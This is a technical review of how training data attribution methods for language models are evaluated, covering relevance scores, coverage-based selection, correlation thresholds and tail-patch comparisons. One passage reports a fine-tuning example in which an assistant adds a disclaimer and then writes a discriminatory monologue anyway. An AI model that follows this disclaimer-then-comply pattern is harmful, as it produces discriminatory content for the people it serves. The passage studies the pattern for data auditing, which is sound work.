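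Whether selection relevance penalises long or short texts may depend on the loss. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites the original LoGra paper's warning that outliers are an especially severe problem in language models because a sequence's gradient sums over all its tokens. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) similarly says that LESS uses cosine similarity because long answers would otherwise dominate. Xia and colleagues observed that when the loss is averaged over tokens, short answers have the larger gradients instead.

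It is less clear why the top-ranked examples have such long gradients, since the ranking uses normalised gradients. Longer gradients may also tend to align better with test gradients. A saturated training example has a short gradient that may have little in common with any test gradient, which would put its score near zero. Checking this would require the gradient lengths for each selection, which the published tables don't include.

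Schoenegger and Roth found that the rankings stayed much the same when the weights didn't have to sum to one. This seems to count against gradient length as the main cause and to suggest that direction matters too, because without that constraint the weights can shrink a long gradient and its length no longer matters. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. With a single example and any non-negative weight allowed, the best score is −10 log₁₀(1 − c²) if the cosine c is positive and 0 dB otherwise. An example chosen for a score near zero should therefore get about 0 dB, and a well-aligned one should do better, which would reverse the published order. The appendix gives statistics for the weights in these versions but not the rankings.

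Rescaling the gradients would help separate the two explanations. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients as three ways to represent an example, and selection relevance could use any of them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* divides its influence scores by a measure of the training gradient's length to favour alignment over size. Suppose ten selected gradients of length 1 are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the test gradient. They score +0.5 dB, compared with −0.4 dB for ten unrelated gradients of the same length. If the least influential examples still ranked first after rescaling, length would not be the explanation. Schoenegger and Roth already store the gradients, so this check would need no further training.

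They don't determine why the scores are low. One possibility they raise is that the fine-tuning data contains too few influential examples for the methods to find, though they note that BM25's high scores suggest that relevant examples do exist, at least in terms of shared words.

### Balancing influence with coverage

Schoenegger and Roth's remedy is to choose examples that represent the top of the ranking, instead of simply taking the first k. They treat this as a facility-location problem, named after the task of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the "customers" are the 100 highest-ranked examples and the "warehouses" are the selected ones. The coverage of a selection S is

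F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(i, j)

The sum runs over all 100 candidates i. Each candidate contributes its similarity to the closest selected example j, so selecting a second copy of a document adds almost nothing to the total.

The algorithm picks one example at a time. At each step, it calculates how much each remaining candidate j would add to the coverage, written Δⱼ, and takes the candidate with the highest value of

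(Δⱼ + 1)^λ / cⱼ^(1−λ)

The cost cⱼ ranges from 1 for the most influential candidate to 100 for the least influential. At λ = 0, the selection is the ordinary top k.

A smaller case with four candidates shows how λ works. A and B are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, C and D have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The costs of A, B, C and D are 1, 1.5, 3 and 4. A is picked first at both λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.5. After that, B would add only 0.1 to the coverage, while C would add 1.6. At λ = 0.5, C is picked second, with a score of 0.93 against 0.86 for B. At λ = 0.25, influence counts for more, so B is picked second, with a score of 0.76 against 0.56 for C.

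*SubZeroCore* (2025), which uses facility location to choose training data, cites a classical guarantee that picking one item at a time reaches at least about 63% of the best possible value for functions like facility location. For Schoenegger and Roth's method, the guarantee can apply only at λ = 1, because lower values trade some coverage for influence.

*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a reason to expect that coverage helps rebuild gradients. Replacing each example in a dataset with the nearest selected example changes the total gradient by at most the sum of the distances between the examples and their replacements. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) computes the same sum from final-layer gradients only, which makes it practical for neural networks. But the bound applies only to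 the total gradient of the examples being covered. The test instance is not one of the 100 candidates, so a selection can represent the candidates well and still match the test gradient poorly.

The gains were small compared with the gap to random selection. For the most influential examples, full coverage raised the score from −22.87 to −19.54 dB with DataInf and from −22.28 to −19.28 dB with LESS. The DataInf gain cuts the squared error by more than half, but the error is still about 90 times the test gradient's squared length.

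More varied gradients can produce a gain like this without making a selection more relevant. Ten identical gradients of length 14, at right angles to the test gradient, score −22.9 dB. If the ten are also at right angles to each other, their average is much shorter and the score rises to −13.1 dB, even though none of them is related to the output.

DIVINE, which rewards differences between examples instead of coverage, scored −17.31 dB for DataInf's most influential examples, higher than facility location. The advantage comes mainly from OLMo, where DIVINE scored −15.48 dB and full coverage −22.22 dB. On Qwen, facility location scored 1.3 dB higher. Schoenegger and Roth prefer coverage because a method that rewards differences can favour outliers, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that DIVINE has this drawback.

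With BM25, a balance of word overlap and coverage worked best. For selections of 10 examples, λ = 0.5 raised the score from +22.24 to +30.00 dB, while full coverage (λ = 1) lowered it to +15.50 dB. Schoenegger and Roth expected the drop, because at λ = 1 the choice among the top 100 no longer depends on word overlap. The gains were small for selections of 1 and 25 examples.

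## Correlation and the threshold above which selections help

Selection relevance can substitute for fine-tuning only if training the model on high-scoring selections makes the original prediction more likely. Schoenegger and Roth checked this with Spearman correlations between relevance and their two fine-tuning measures. Across all selections, relevance had almost no correlation with prediction support (0.09) or prediction shift (0.07). For selections that scored above 0 dB, the correlations rose to 0.58 and 0.37, respectively.

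### Why the relationship might start at zero

Schoenegger and Roth argue that this should be expected, because training on examples unrelated to an output shouldn't consistently raise or lower its likelihood, so differences between poor scores shouldn't matter. In line with this, their scatter plot shows support centred on zero when relevance is low, with no tendency to rise or fall as relevance changes. They then propose a rule: if a selection's relevance is above 0 dB, training on it will raise the likelihood of the original prediction more than training on random examples will (positive support), and otherwise it won't. They chart the rule's success rates but don't state them in the text, and conclude that relevance is indicative of fine-tuning success.

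A threshold rule can be reliable even when the overall correlation is very low. Suppose a tenth of all selections score above 0 dB and all of these have positive support, while half of the rest have positive support, regardless of score. If the positive values are about the same size in both groups, the overall Spearman correlation is only about 0.14.

The arithmetic also partly supports the rule. A score above 0 dB requires the rebuilt gradient to point partly the same way as the test gradient. If the weights used to rebuild it are nearly equal, as they seem to have been for most selections, the rebuilt gradient is close to the average gradient that a training step uses. A small, plain gradient step should then raise the output's likelihood.

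But positive support requires a larger rise than random examples produce, and a selection just above the threshold may not produce one. For example, if the test gradient has length 1 and the selection's average gradient has length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.1 with it, the selection scores +0.04 dB and its dot product with the test gradient is 0.01. A random batch whose average gradient has length 0.9 and a cosine of 0.02 scores −2.5 dB, about the usual score for random examples, but its dot product is 0.018. A step on the random batch therefore raises the likelihood almost twice as much, so the selection has negative support even though it is above the threshold.

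Support may also average out to zero below the threshold because helpful and harmful selections cancel out. Long gradients can push even a relevant selection far below 0 dB, and the "most helpful" and "most harmful" examples get nearly the same relevance scores. If the attribution methods worked perfectly, helpful selections would have positive support and harmful ones negative support, at about the same relevance. Pooled, they would centre on zero and show no correlation, just as unrelated selections would. Average support for each selection strategy would distinguish these explanations, but the published tables break the results down only by attribution method and model.

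Schoenegger and Roth write in the abstract that the score can predict whether a set of examples supports or undermines a prediction. "Undermines" seems too strong. If support is centred on zero below the threshold, a low score is no reason to expect a selection to undermine the prediction.

### The breakdown by method and model

The appendix gives separate correlations for each attribution method and model, which change the picture considerably:

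| Method | Model | Support, all | Support, above 0 dB | Shift, all | Shift, above 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Llama | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| BM25 | OLMo | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| BM25 | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| DataInf | Llama | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| DataInf | OLMo | 0.03 | −0.42 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| DataInf | Qwen | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| LESS | Llama | 0.07 | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
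| LESS | OLMo | 0.03 | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| LESS | Qwen | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The BM25 rows are the best evidence for the threshold. Restricting data to a narrower range usually weakens a correlation, but here the correlation with support at least doubles for all three models. Differences between attribution methods can't explain the increase, because each row contains only one method. The increase is consistent with relevance starting to matter somewhere around zero.

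For DataInf and LESS, relevance score and support are negatively correlated among selections above 0 dB in all six cases. The relationship is clear for OLMo but may not exist for Qwen. The tables don't include confidence intervals or the number of selections. Even if the selections were independent, it would take roughly 1,000 of them to distinguish a correlation of −0.06 from zero.

A narrow range of scores probably contributes to these results. Even the best gradient-based strategies average just below 0 dB, so their selections that score above zero are probably only just above it, while BM25's can be 20 or 30 dB above it. Even if relevance has the same relationship with support for every method, the correlation will be weaker where the scores hardly vary. However, a narrow range can only weaken a positive correlation, not turn it into −0.42.

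Differences in the length of the test gradient might weaken or even reverse the correlation between score and effect across outputs. Relevance measures the error relative to this length, while support does not. Suppose the same selection has an average gradient of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.2 with two test gradients, one of length 1 and the other of length 0.5. It scores +0.13 dB for the first and +0.18 dB for the second, but a small plain step raises the log-likelihood of the second output by only half as much. Confident outputs tend to have short gradients, so across many outputs the higher scores could go with the smaller effects. This is a guess about the cause, but it would be easy to test by comparing different selections for the same output.

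Selections can all support the prediction even when their relevance scores correlate negatively with their support. For example, relevance scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 dB with support of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 give a correlation of −1, but all three support values are positive. The zero-decibel rule concerns only the sign of the support, not whether support rises with the score. DataInf and LESS selections could therefore follow the rule above 0 dB even though a higher score does not indicate stronger support. Each method's success rate would show whether they do.

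All nine correlations with prediction shift are positive, and they are generally highest for DataInf and LESS. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because shift doesn't measure direction. A selection with almost no gradient scores close to 0 dB and barely moves the model. A higher score requires a gradient that is longer as well as better aligned, and a longer gradient moves the predictions further. For DataInf and LESS on OLMo, relevance above the threshold is quite informative about how far a selection moves the model's predictions, but higher scores go with less support for the original prediction.

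Schoenegger and Roth also checked whether choosing examples for coverage changes the correlations. Doing so significantly increased them for LESS at all four settings of λ above zero, and significantly reduced them only for BM25 at λ = 1, where only coverage counts. They take this as a good sign, because a general drop would have suggested that coverage improves relevance while weakening support for the prediction.

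### How pooling can produce a correlation of 0.58

The pooled correlation with support, 0.58, is higher than any of the nine separate ones. If relevance and support were distributed the same way in every group, the pooled figure would be an average of the nine, weighted by the number of selections. That average is 0.03 with equal weights, and it could not exceed 0.53 even if nearly all the selections above 0 dB came from BM25. Differences between the groups must therefore contribute to the pooled correlation, and the obvious candidate is the difference between BM25 and the two gradient-based methods.

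A small made-up example shows how this works:

| Method | Relevance | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.1 dB | 0.01 |
| Gradient-based | 0.2 dB | 0.03 |
| Gradient-based | 0.3 dB | 0.02 |
| Gradient-based | 0.4 dB | −0.01 |
| Word overlap | 5 dB | 0.08 |
| Word overlap | 12 dB | 0.10 |
| Word overlap | 20 dB | 0.06 |
| Word overlap | 30 dB | 0.15 |

The Spearman correlation between relevance score and support is 0.76 across all eight selections, mostly because every word-overlap selection has a higher relevance score and more support than every gradient-based one. The correlation is −0.4 within the gradient-based method and +0.4 within the word-overlap method.

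Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give an approximate formula for such cases. They developed it for data like repeated blood tests on the same patients, where the correlation between two measurements can differ between patients and within one patient. For large groups,

ρ(pooled) ≈ ρ(between) √(I₁I₂) + ρ(within) √((1 − I₁)(1 − I₂))

The between-group correlation compares the groups' medians, and the within-group correlation compares values after adjusting for group. I₁ and I₂ measure, for each of the two variables, how similar the ranks of two values from the same group tend to be. If both are 0.5, the pooled correlation is the average of the between-group and within-group correlations. If both are close to 1, a value's group nearly determines its rank, and the between-group correlation mostly determines the pooled correlation.

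The two square roots never add up to more than 1, so a pooled correlation of 0.58 with a lower within-group correlation requires a between-group correlation above 0.58. For instance, if the within-group correlation were 0.2 and I₁ and I₂ were both 0.5, the between-group correlation would have to be 0.96. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because there are only nine groups.

The difference between methods is real, and for some purposes it is useful. Someone deciding whether to show a reader a selection from BM25 or one from DataInf wants to know which is more likely to support the output, and relevance seems to help predict that. But the evidence amounts to little more than one comparison, between BM25 and two gradient-based methods that behave alike. Any other feature that distinguishes BM25's selections, such as the number of words they share with the test instance, would explain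 the result equally well. Correlating support with the BM25 score itself would help test this. If that correlation is as high as the one with relevance, the gradients add nothing.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, the same two researchers also compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low overall and varied by task. BM25 and DataInf are therefore likely to select different sorts of examples for the same output, so a result for one may not carry over to the other.

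Each of the nine groups mixes selection strategies and probably selection sizes. The BM25 correlations of about 0.5 could partly reflect a contrast between the examples BM25 scores as most and least similar, or between outputs that have a very close match in the training data and outputs that don't.

### Are the highest scores due to near-copies?

BM25's top ten examples average +22.24 dB, which requires an almost perfect match with the test gradient. If they include near-copies of the test instance, the experiment starts to resemble the control in which the model trains on the test instance itself, and success is much less surprising.

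At that average score, the squared errors for all test instances total about 0.6% of the summed squared lengths of their gradients. Test instances scoring 0 dB or less can therefore account for at most 0.6% of that sum. Either nearly all test instances have an extremely close match among the candidates, or a few with very long gradients do and dominate the average. In the second case, most BM25 selections could have far lower scores. The median score would show which is true.

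The dataset seems to contain families of similar entries. In a case study of one output, Schoenegger and Roth found that DataInf's top five examples included several with highly similar prompts. If such families are common, many test instances will have similar entries among the candidates. BM25's average is still +15.50 dB at λ = 1, which also suggests that such families exist. Choosing for coverage alone, as this setting does, would usually miss a single isolated near-copy but would probably include at least one member of a large family.

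Shared answer formats alone are unlikely to explain scores this high. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* describes an experiment that put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON. After correction for noise in individual gradients, the average cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same answer format, and near zero for the same benchmark with different kinds of format. A cosine of 0.4 allows a relevance score of at most +0.8 dB. So a selection of examples that share only a format with the test instance could pass the zero-decibel threshold, but its score would be far below 20 dB.

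Near-copies alone could also produce BM25's correlation with support, because selections that contain one would tend to have higher relevance and higher support than selections that don't. The effect should be clearest for selections of one example, where training on a near-copy is almost the same as training on the test instance. With ten examples, relevance can stay just as high, but the near-copy has only a tenth of the weight in the average gradient used for the training step.

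Schoenegger and Roth don't report checking for near-copies, so the question remains open. A near-copy can be a good explanation, because if the model answers a question in almost the same words as a training example, the answer may well have come from that example. But a text search would find the example without gradients, and the rule's success on near-copies is weak evidence of how well it would work on other examples.

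The best check is to run the analysis with and without near-copies. One simple way to identify them is to measure the share of the test instance's eight-word sequences that also occur in a training example. An experimenter could remove every candidate above, say, 50%, select again from the rest, and see whether the correlation and the success rate fall. It also helps to measure overlap separately for prompts and responses, because two maths problems from the same template may share nearly all of their wording but have different answers. Training on one then tests something different from training on a true duplicate.

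### What happens when the cut-off moves

Schoenegger and Roth report correlations with a cut-off of 0 dB and with no cut-off. Zero is a reasonable choice because it has a meaning independent of the fine-tuning results, as the score at which a vector of zeros would do equally well. But selections may begin to beat random examples at a different score, and results for only these two cases don't show where the relationship begins.

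Moving the cut-off changes both which methods are in the sample and how high the scores are. If nearly all the gradient-based selections above zero are below +1 dB, a cut-off of +1 dB would remove them. The pooled correlation would then describe almost only BM25 and might fall, even if relevance predicts support as well as before. A cut-off of −1 dB would add many more of the least influential selections, and the pooled correlation could rise or fall.

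Success rates have a related problem, because the selections far above a threshold can hide what happens close to it. The figures in this table are invented:

| Relevance | Selections | Positive support |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 dB | 9,000 | 50% |
| 0 to 1 dB | 400 | 52% |
| Above 1 dB | 600 | 90% |

Support is positive for 75% of the selections above 0 dB, but for barely more than half of those between 0 and 1 dB. The zero-decibel rule's success therefore comes from the scores above 1 dB. If most DataInf and LESS selections scored between 0 and 1 dB, the rule would be of little use for them.

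Overall accuracy, calculated from the same table, hides the rule's value. The rule is right for 748 selections above zero (208 and 540) and 4,500 below it, or 52.5% of the total. Predicting positive support for every selection would be right just as often. The rule is useful because 75% of selections above the threshold have positive support, compared with 52.5% of all selections.

### Setting and checking a threshold in a new study

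It is best to fix the threshold before looking at the fine-tuning results. Zero decibels is the obvious default. A threshold based on random selections may be better, such as the score that only 5% of random batches with the same size and answer format exceed. This accounts for the effects of format and selection size and needs no fine-tuning.

If the threshold has to come from fine-tuning results, it should be chosen on one set of test instances and evaluated on another. All selections for one test instance share the same output and test gradient, so they belong in the same set. Near-duplicate test instances should also stay together. Otherwise, the evaluation partly reuses the data used to choose the threshold.

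A paper should report success rates above and below the threshold, along with the base rate and the number of selections. Rates for several bands of relevance, as in the invented table, are better than rates for everything above a series of cut-offs, because they show where support begins and whether it keeps rising. The main figures should be for one method at one selection size, because a pooled rate can look good when only one method is doing well.

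A validation study should report the correlation within each method alongside the pooled correlation. Tu and colleagues' R package, rankCorr, estimates pooled, between-group and within-group correlations.

Correlations are also worth calculating within each test instance, by taking several selections for the same output, correlating their relevance with their support, and averaging the results over all outputs. Schoenegger and Roth average per-instance rank correlations in their comparison of 12 attribution methods, although they compare rankings of the training data. For relevance and support, this would remove the effect of test-gradient length and match how people would use the score, since they have one output to explain and several selections to choose from. It needs at least five or so selections per output, all from the same method and of the same size, which could come from different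 settings of λ.

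## What the test has shown about attribution methods

Most published studies that use the test compare attribution methods. They show that gradient-based methods can find examples that change a model's behavior when it is fine-tuned on them, and that texts a reader would call relevant often change it less. Results for BM25, the word-overlap baseline, differ sharply between studies.

### Facts in an 8-billion-parameter model

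Chang and colleagues ran the first large comparison, on 5,415 facts, to evaluate their own method, TrackStar. It scores a training text against a test prompt and its answer as follows:

1. Calculate the loss gradient of each and divide every entry by its typical size, which the optimiser recorded during pretraining.
2. Compress both gradients to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Shrink the directions in which many gradients are large, as the inverse Hessian does in an influence function. The estimate of these directions mixes gradients from training texts with gradients from the test prompts, so it also shrinks whatever the prompts have in common, such as the words "is located in the following country".
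4. Scale both gradients to length 1 and take their dot product.

The other methods include BM25, TRAK and Gecko, a text-embedding model that compares texts by meaning. In the table, "finds the fact" is the share of facts stated in at least one of their top ten texts. The tail-patch scores are averages over the same ten texts.

| Method | Wikipedia, finds the fact | Wikipedia, tail-patch | C4, finds the fact | C4, tail-patch |
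|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | | +0.52% | | |
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% | | |
| Gradient dot product | 11.4% | +0.35% | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 41.3% | +0.71% | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The Wikipedia candidates are 19.6 million sentences, and the C4 candidates are all 365 million texts the model trained on. All the gradient scores except TRAK and the Wikipedia dot product include the division in step 1. For C4, a separate language model judged whether each passage states the fact, with error rates of a little over 10% in each direction.

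TrackStar's examples raise the answer's probability more than twice as much as BM25's on both collections, although BM25 is much better at finding texts that state the fact. The result also held on Wikipedia with two other sets of prompt templates. TrackStar scored +1.16% and +0.79% with these, compared with +0.57% and +0.22% for BM25.

Chang and colleagues don't report scores for random examples, but TRAK's scores are a rough substitute, because TRAK almost never found a relevant sentence and its top ten examples had almost no effect on average. BM25's +0.41% is therefore probably a real but smaller effect.

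TrackStar leads regardless of how many examples the average includes, but the order of Gecko and BM25 depends on the number. Gecko is ahead of BM25 for the top example (+0.94% against +0.81%), level for the top three, and behind for the top ten.

### Why sentences that state a fact move the model less

Fine-tuning on sentences known to state a fact raised the fact's probability by 0.52 points, while fine-tuning on TrackStar's selection raised it by 0.90 points, even though half of the selected examples did not contain a sentence stating the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that stating a fact differs from influencing a model's prediction of it. They looked at what TrackStar retrieved from C4 to see how examples that don't state a fact influence its prediction.

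Many of the passages seem to strengthen a general expectation instead of teaching the fact. About 62% contain at least part of the answer, which could make the model more likely to produce that answer whatever the question. For the prompt about Alemayehu Shumye dying in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of a professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The next is a comment on a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in its title. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage is about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. It mentions neither Disneyland nor Walt Disney, but its sentence pattern matches the prompt's.

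Other passages support the answer through a short chain of reasoning. For example, when the model correctly gave Dutch as the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage recorded that he was born in Amsterdam. Others have no visible connection to the answer, such as a podcast announcement in the case of a question about where Cadillac was founded.

The share of retrieved passages that state the fact also depends on how often the fact occurs. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 texts, nearly 40% of the retrieved passages state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one name. Rarer facts have more partial matches. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model guesses at these facts, for example by inferring a nationality from a person's name. The share that state the fact also drops for the most common facts, possibly because of saturation.

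This comparison favors TrackStar, though. TrackStar searched 19.6 million sentences for the ones whose gradients best match the test gradient, which is close to what the fine-tuning test measures. Nobody selected the fact-stating sentences for their effect, and there are only about 2.5 of them per fact. TrackStar's top picks could easily beat them even if fact-stating sentences were far more effective than most. A comparison with random sentences that mention the same answer would show how much stating the fact adds.

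A training step also spreads its effect over the whole text. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They then split each document's attribution score into the contributions of its tokens. The useful evidence was in a few tokens, but the model had often learned these so well that their gradients were small. In one case, scoring with the standard loss ranked a true source document 582nd out of 1,000.

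Yu and colleagues fixed this by dividing out the error signal, 1 − p, that shrinks the gradients of well-learned tokens, and by averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of their hardest settings, the plain dot product found 1% of the true sources. Either change alone raised this to 30–35%, and both together to 100%.

Given these results, a low tail-patch score is weaker evidence that the model learned the fact elsewhere. The tail-patch step uses the standard loss on every token, so training on a source like the one ranked 582nd would change the model very little. Correcting for saturation could therefore make a method better at finding true sources without raising its tail-patch score, and could even lower the score.

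Chang and colleagues found that the two goals align more closely as models improve. TrackStar ranked fact-stating sentences higher for larger models and for later pretraining checkpoints, but the gap remained at 8 billion parameters.

### Why cosine similarity beats the dot product

Scaling the gradients to length 1 improved TrackStar more than any other single change. In the simplest version, without the corrections in steps 1 and 3, it raised the Wikipedia score from +0.35% to +0.65%. Correcting for common directions then raised the score to +0.85%, and the remaining refinements to +0.90%. On C4, switching from the dot product to cosine raised the score from +0.04% to +1.95%.

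One explanation is the optimiser, because cosine is the better predictor when all updates have about the same length. This may well have been the case in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Pretraining averaged gradients over batches of 1,024 texts. If the texts' gradients are mostly unrelated, such an average is about 32 times smaller than a single text's gradient, which would therefore be unusually large for an optimiser that had adapted to the averages. Their optimiser, Adafactor, normally caps large updates, so most tail-patch steps may have been nearly equal in length.

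But the optimiser can't be the whole explanation, because cosine also improves retrieval, which involves no training step. In the simplest version, cosine raised the share of facts with a sentence stating the fact in the top ten from 11.4% to 35.8%. On C4, Chang and colleagues found that the dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant texts. They sum the gradient over every token in a text, and C4 texts can be up to 2,048 tokens long. Wikipedia sentences are much shorter, which would explain why the dot product did less badly there.

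Results are similar when all the texts have the same length. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on 233,000 passages of exactly 512 tokens, then ran their batched version of the test on 487 other passages. The plain dot product scored 4.66, against 0.39 for random examples. Among existing methods, TRAK scored highest (7.77), followed by LoGRA (6.34) and EK-FAC (5.54), which both correct for curvature.

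TRAK came last in one study and first in another. Equal lengths probably helped, but the two studies also used different versions of the method. Li and colleagues used ordinary loss gradients. Chang and colleagues used gradients of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with a correction per text instead of per token. They blame this choice and the lack of normalisation for most of the failure. A score for "TRAK" or "TrackStar" therefore applies only to the implementation tested.

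Repeating the tail-patch test with plain gradient steps would show how much of cosine's advantage over the dot product comes from the optimiser. If the optimiser is the main reason, the dot product should do about as well as cosine. If the dot product is retrieving irrelevant texts, cosine should still do much better.

### Responses from fine-tuned models

In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and is the largest model in these comparisons. They had each model respond to 1,000 prompts and traced the responses to its fine-tuning data, which held 2.2 million examples for OLMo and 3.8 million for Apertus. LoRIF stores each compressed gradient as the product of two thin matrices, which saves enough space for the random projection to keep more detail. RepSim, the only method in the table that doesn't use gradients, compares the model's internal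 representations of two texts.

| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Stored data (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | RepSim | 0.144 ± 0.04 | 17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient dot product | 0.411 ± 0.04 | 1,639 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 0.546 ± 0.04 | 1,639 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, less detail | 0.495 ± 0.05 | 81 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, more detail | 0.986 ± 0.07 | 647 |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 0.177 ± 0.04 | 1,815 |
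| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, less detail | 0.262 ± 0.03 | 334 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, more detail | 0.391 ± 0.04 | 1,335 |

The most informative comparison is between the two LoRIF rows for OLMo, which use the same attribution formula. The version that keeps 64 times as many dimensions scores twice as high on the test. Compression therefore affects the result at least as much as the choice between LoRIF and LoGRA, and a method may do badly just because its gradients were compressed too far.

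The scores are lower for Apertus than for OLMo, but the settings also differed, so the gap doesn't show that attribution gets harder with model size. Li and colleagues used the top 8 examples and a learning rate of 0.00001 for OLMo, and the top 48 examples and 0.000003 for Apertus. The scores also can't be compared with those for short facts, because the responses are so long. RepSim's score of 0.144 is reliably above zero, but there is no random baseline, and a fine-tuning step on any example in the same chat format might achieve that.

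RepSim's low tail-patch score shows that relevance and influence also differ on queries that aren't about facts. Li and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the relevance of each method's top example from 1 to 5. RepSim averaged 2.83 and LoGRA 2.49, although LoGRA's tail-patch score was almost four times RepSim's. The more detailed version of LoRIF did best on both measures, with an average relevance of 3.04.

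One OLMo training example shows how hard this gap can be to interpret. The assistant in the example considers the safety problems with a request for a discriminatory monologue, adds a disclaimer and writes the monologue anyway. LoRIF and LoGRA ranked this example first for many sensitive prompts on quite different subjects, including a legal negligence case and the psychological effects of verbal abuse. The examples RepSim selected were closer in topic but had much less effect in the tail-patch test.

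Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying, which would be valuable to know when auditing the data. But an example that ranks first for many different prompts could also be an outlier with a large effect on almost everything. Taking a training step on that example and measuring the effect on harmless prompts, such as maths questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

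### The clash over BM25 and TrackStar

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, by Berdoz and colleagues, reports the opposite order for BM25 and TrackStar. They traced text generated by their Wikipedia and Gutenberg models, which both use the GPT-2 architecture. Their own method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps on the generated text, making the text more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. Training examples whose loss differs most between the copies rank highest. The table gives the absolute tail-patch scores.

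| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 103.0% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 355.1% |

On Wikipedia, TrackStar's lead over random examples is at most 2.7 percentage points across the seven selection sizes tested. BM25 does far better than TrackStar and beats even DABGO for the top example. The two studies differ in many ways, so the reversal has several possible causes, but the published figures rule out some of them.

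Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on the selected examples in separate steps, while Berdoz and colleagues fine-tuned on them as a batch. The two procedures are the same when there is only one example. The gap between BM25 and TrackStar on Wikipedia is widest for the top example, so batching doesn't explain the gap.

Berdoz and colleagues ran TrackStar without the gradients from test prompts in step 3, as Chang and colleagues did for open-ended text. In the fact experiment, leaving them out lowered TrackStar's tail-patch score only from +0.90% to +0.87%, which is still twice BM25's score. The omission could matter more for other kinds of text, but it would have to matter far more to explain Berdoz and colleagues' result.

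The published figures are absolute changes, so BM25's examples could in principle be making the generated text less likely. This is very implausible for the top example on Wikipedia, where TrackStar's signed average can't be higher than 3.9%. A likelihood can't fall by more than 100%, so for BM25's signed average to be below 3.9%, at least 20 of the 25 texts would have to lose most of their likelihood while the few others became several times more likely. For the top ten, an average change of 57% could consist entirely of falls, so the published figures don't rule out a reversal.

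**Model size.** Berdoz and colleagues' models are much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model. But Li and colleagues' gradient-based methods beat random examples by more than ten to one on GPT-2-small, which was trained on about half as many tokens as the Wikipedia model. Gradient-based attribution can therefore work on small models, although neither of Li and colleagues' papers reports a tail-patch score for TrackStar itself.

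The kind of text being attributed probably explains much of BM25's strength. A short fact gives BM25 only a few words to match, while a generated encyclopaedia sentence may share a whole phrase with a training example. When prompted with "Ancient Rome.", the Wikipedia model described the civilisation as "centered on the city of Rome", which occurs word for word in a training abstract. On Gutenberg, where style matters more than shared names and phrases, BM25 did worse than Gecko at every selection size. Schoenegger and Roth also used model-generated text, and their results fit this pattern, since BM25's selections seem to have supported the text better than those of DataInf and LESS.

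Yu and colleagues likewise trace conflicting results for BM25 to benchmarks that differ in several respects. In their controlled datasets, BM25 did well throughout because the invented names occurred only in relevant documents. TRAK found about 90% of the true sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. These results show that a method's performance can depend heavily on the data, but because they measure retrieval, they don't show which documents would change the model's behavior.

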